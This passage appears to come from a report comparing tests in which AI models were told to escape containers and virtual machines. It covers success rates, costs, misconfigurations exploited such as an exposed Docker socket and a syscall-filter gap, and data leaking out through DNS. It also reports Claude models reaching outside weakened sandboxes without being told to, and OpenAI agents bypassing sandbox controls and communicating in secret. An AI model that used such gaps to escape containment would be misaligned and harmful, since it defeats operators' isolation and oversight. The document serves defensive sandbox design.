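|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Escaped all 8 | Escaped | No escape |
| Claude Opus 5 | Escaped all 8 | No escape | No escape |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Escaped all 8 | No escape | No escape |
| Claude Haiku | Escaped 5 | No escape | No escape |

The cheapest model escaped each of the five easiest containers on its first try, in under four minutes and for less than 30 cents each. This closely matches the results of SandboxEscapeBench, which tested several of the same misconfigurations, including the exposed Docker socket. The two groups used different models and had different interests, so their agreement makes the finding about misconfigured containers reliable.

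The finding about hardened containers is much less certain. Opus 5 attempted the ten containers in the main comparison three times, and the other models apparently attempted them once each. That makes about 12 attempts on the two hardened containers together. If a model could escape from them one time in ten, the chance of seeing no escape in 12 independent attempts would still be considerable:

0.9¹² ≈ 28%

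The attempts were also short. Opus 5's 30 attempts took 81 minutes in total, an average of less than three minutes each. When one of the stronger models couldn't get out of a container, it tried seven to 22 things and then stopped. Escape therefore showed that the hardened containers held against brief attempts, but not that they would hold against a model that kept trying.

Escape also concluded that a model's ability affected the outcome much more than its safety training did. That may be true of the four models it tested, but all of them came from Anthropic. In SandboxEscapeBench, the Claude models almost never refused, while several of OpenAI's often did, so a test with models from other companies might have reached a different conclusion.

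### Whether hardening was enough

Escape's hardened containers held and Trail of Bits' virtual machine did not, but the attacks were very different, so this may not mean that hardened containers are safer than virtual machines.

| Test | Attacker | Effort | What held | What fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marchand and colleagues | Claude Mythos Preview | Up to 100 million tokens per attempt | Nothing, since every container had a planted weakness | All 18 containers |
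| Escape | Four Claude models | $2 per attempt | Hardened runc and gVisor containers | All nine misconfigured containers |
| Trail of Bits | GPT 5.6-Cyber | About 12 hours in the longest round | Firecracker, though the host froze | QEMU and KVM |

GPT 5.6-Cyber, a model built for security work, spent half a day on its hardest escape. Nobody has reported giving it the same amount of time against Escape's hardened containers. The one that runs under runc shares the host's kernel, so the model could attack that kernel directly, without first getting past a hypervisor. This container would probably be an easier target than Firecracker, though that is inferred from the design, not measured. Rashidi found that researchers almost never test isolation designs against one another on a shared benchmark.

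The unreleased OpenAI model found 948 ways to gain root on Linux at about $1,280 each, 640 times Escape's $2 budget. Many of those flaws may be unreachable from inside a hardened container, because its filter blocks the system calls needed to exploit them. Still, $2 is a poor guide to what an attacker would spend on a sandbox that protects many customers.

A hardened sandbox can also fail if the person who configured it missed something. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, describes a test in which nine leading models faced a sandbox that combined Landlock, network isolation and a system-call filter. On paper, this sandbox had more layers than many commercial ones, but models found a gap in the filter, which did not cover every form that a system call can take.

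The evidence supports hardening as a defense against short attempts by the general-purpose models of late 2026. Against hostile code that may run for hours or is backed by a specialized model, only Firecracker held in these tests, and only on one machine. Marchand and colleagues advise developers to treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient, and cite guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that sets a hypervisor as the minimum. Trail of Bits' result shows that the choice of virtual machine also matters, and PwnEscape showed the same for the host kernel beneath it.

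Limiting session length also helps. Trail of Bits recommends short sessions and a fresh environment for each job. An AgentCore session lasts 15 minutes by default, so it would end long before a 12-hour attack finished. But the limit helps less if the attacker's model runs elsewhere and continues in a new session using its saved notes.

These tests defined success as reading a file on the host, so they didn't count data that left by the network, although the containers in SandboxEscapeBench had internet access throughout. AWS's sandbox, which let data out through DNS, could have passed all of them. Red Hat's *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes* (2026) describes a test of one coding agent in three setups, with a microVM, with NVIDIA's OpenShell egress filter, and with both. The microVM protects against kernel attacks, which the egress filter can't stop, but only the filter can keep data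 from leaving. Red Hat sells the microVM product, but its reasoning fits the earlier cases, in which data often leaked from virtual machines whose isolation from the host hadn't been broken.

The tests also told each model to escape, so they measured whether it could, not whether it would try without being told. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, gave Claude models routine tasks in sandboxes that Anthropic had deliberately weakened, with something useful just outside. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. Beyond these tests, The Hacker News reported in *OpenAI AI Agents Demonstrate VM Escapes and Secret Cross-Sandbox Communication* (2026) that OpenAI resumed training its frontier models without live internet access after agents had bypassed sandbox controls.

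Anthropic's measures, which included describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, reduced how often Claude reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%. They take little effort and are worth using for ordinary work. They would probably help less if the model were already following an attacker's instructions, and they don't protect against a malicious package.
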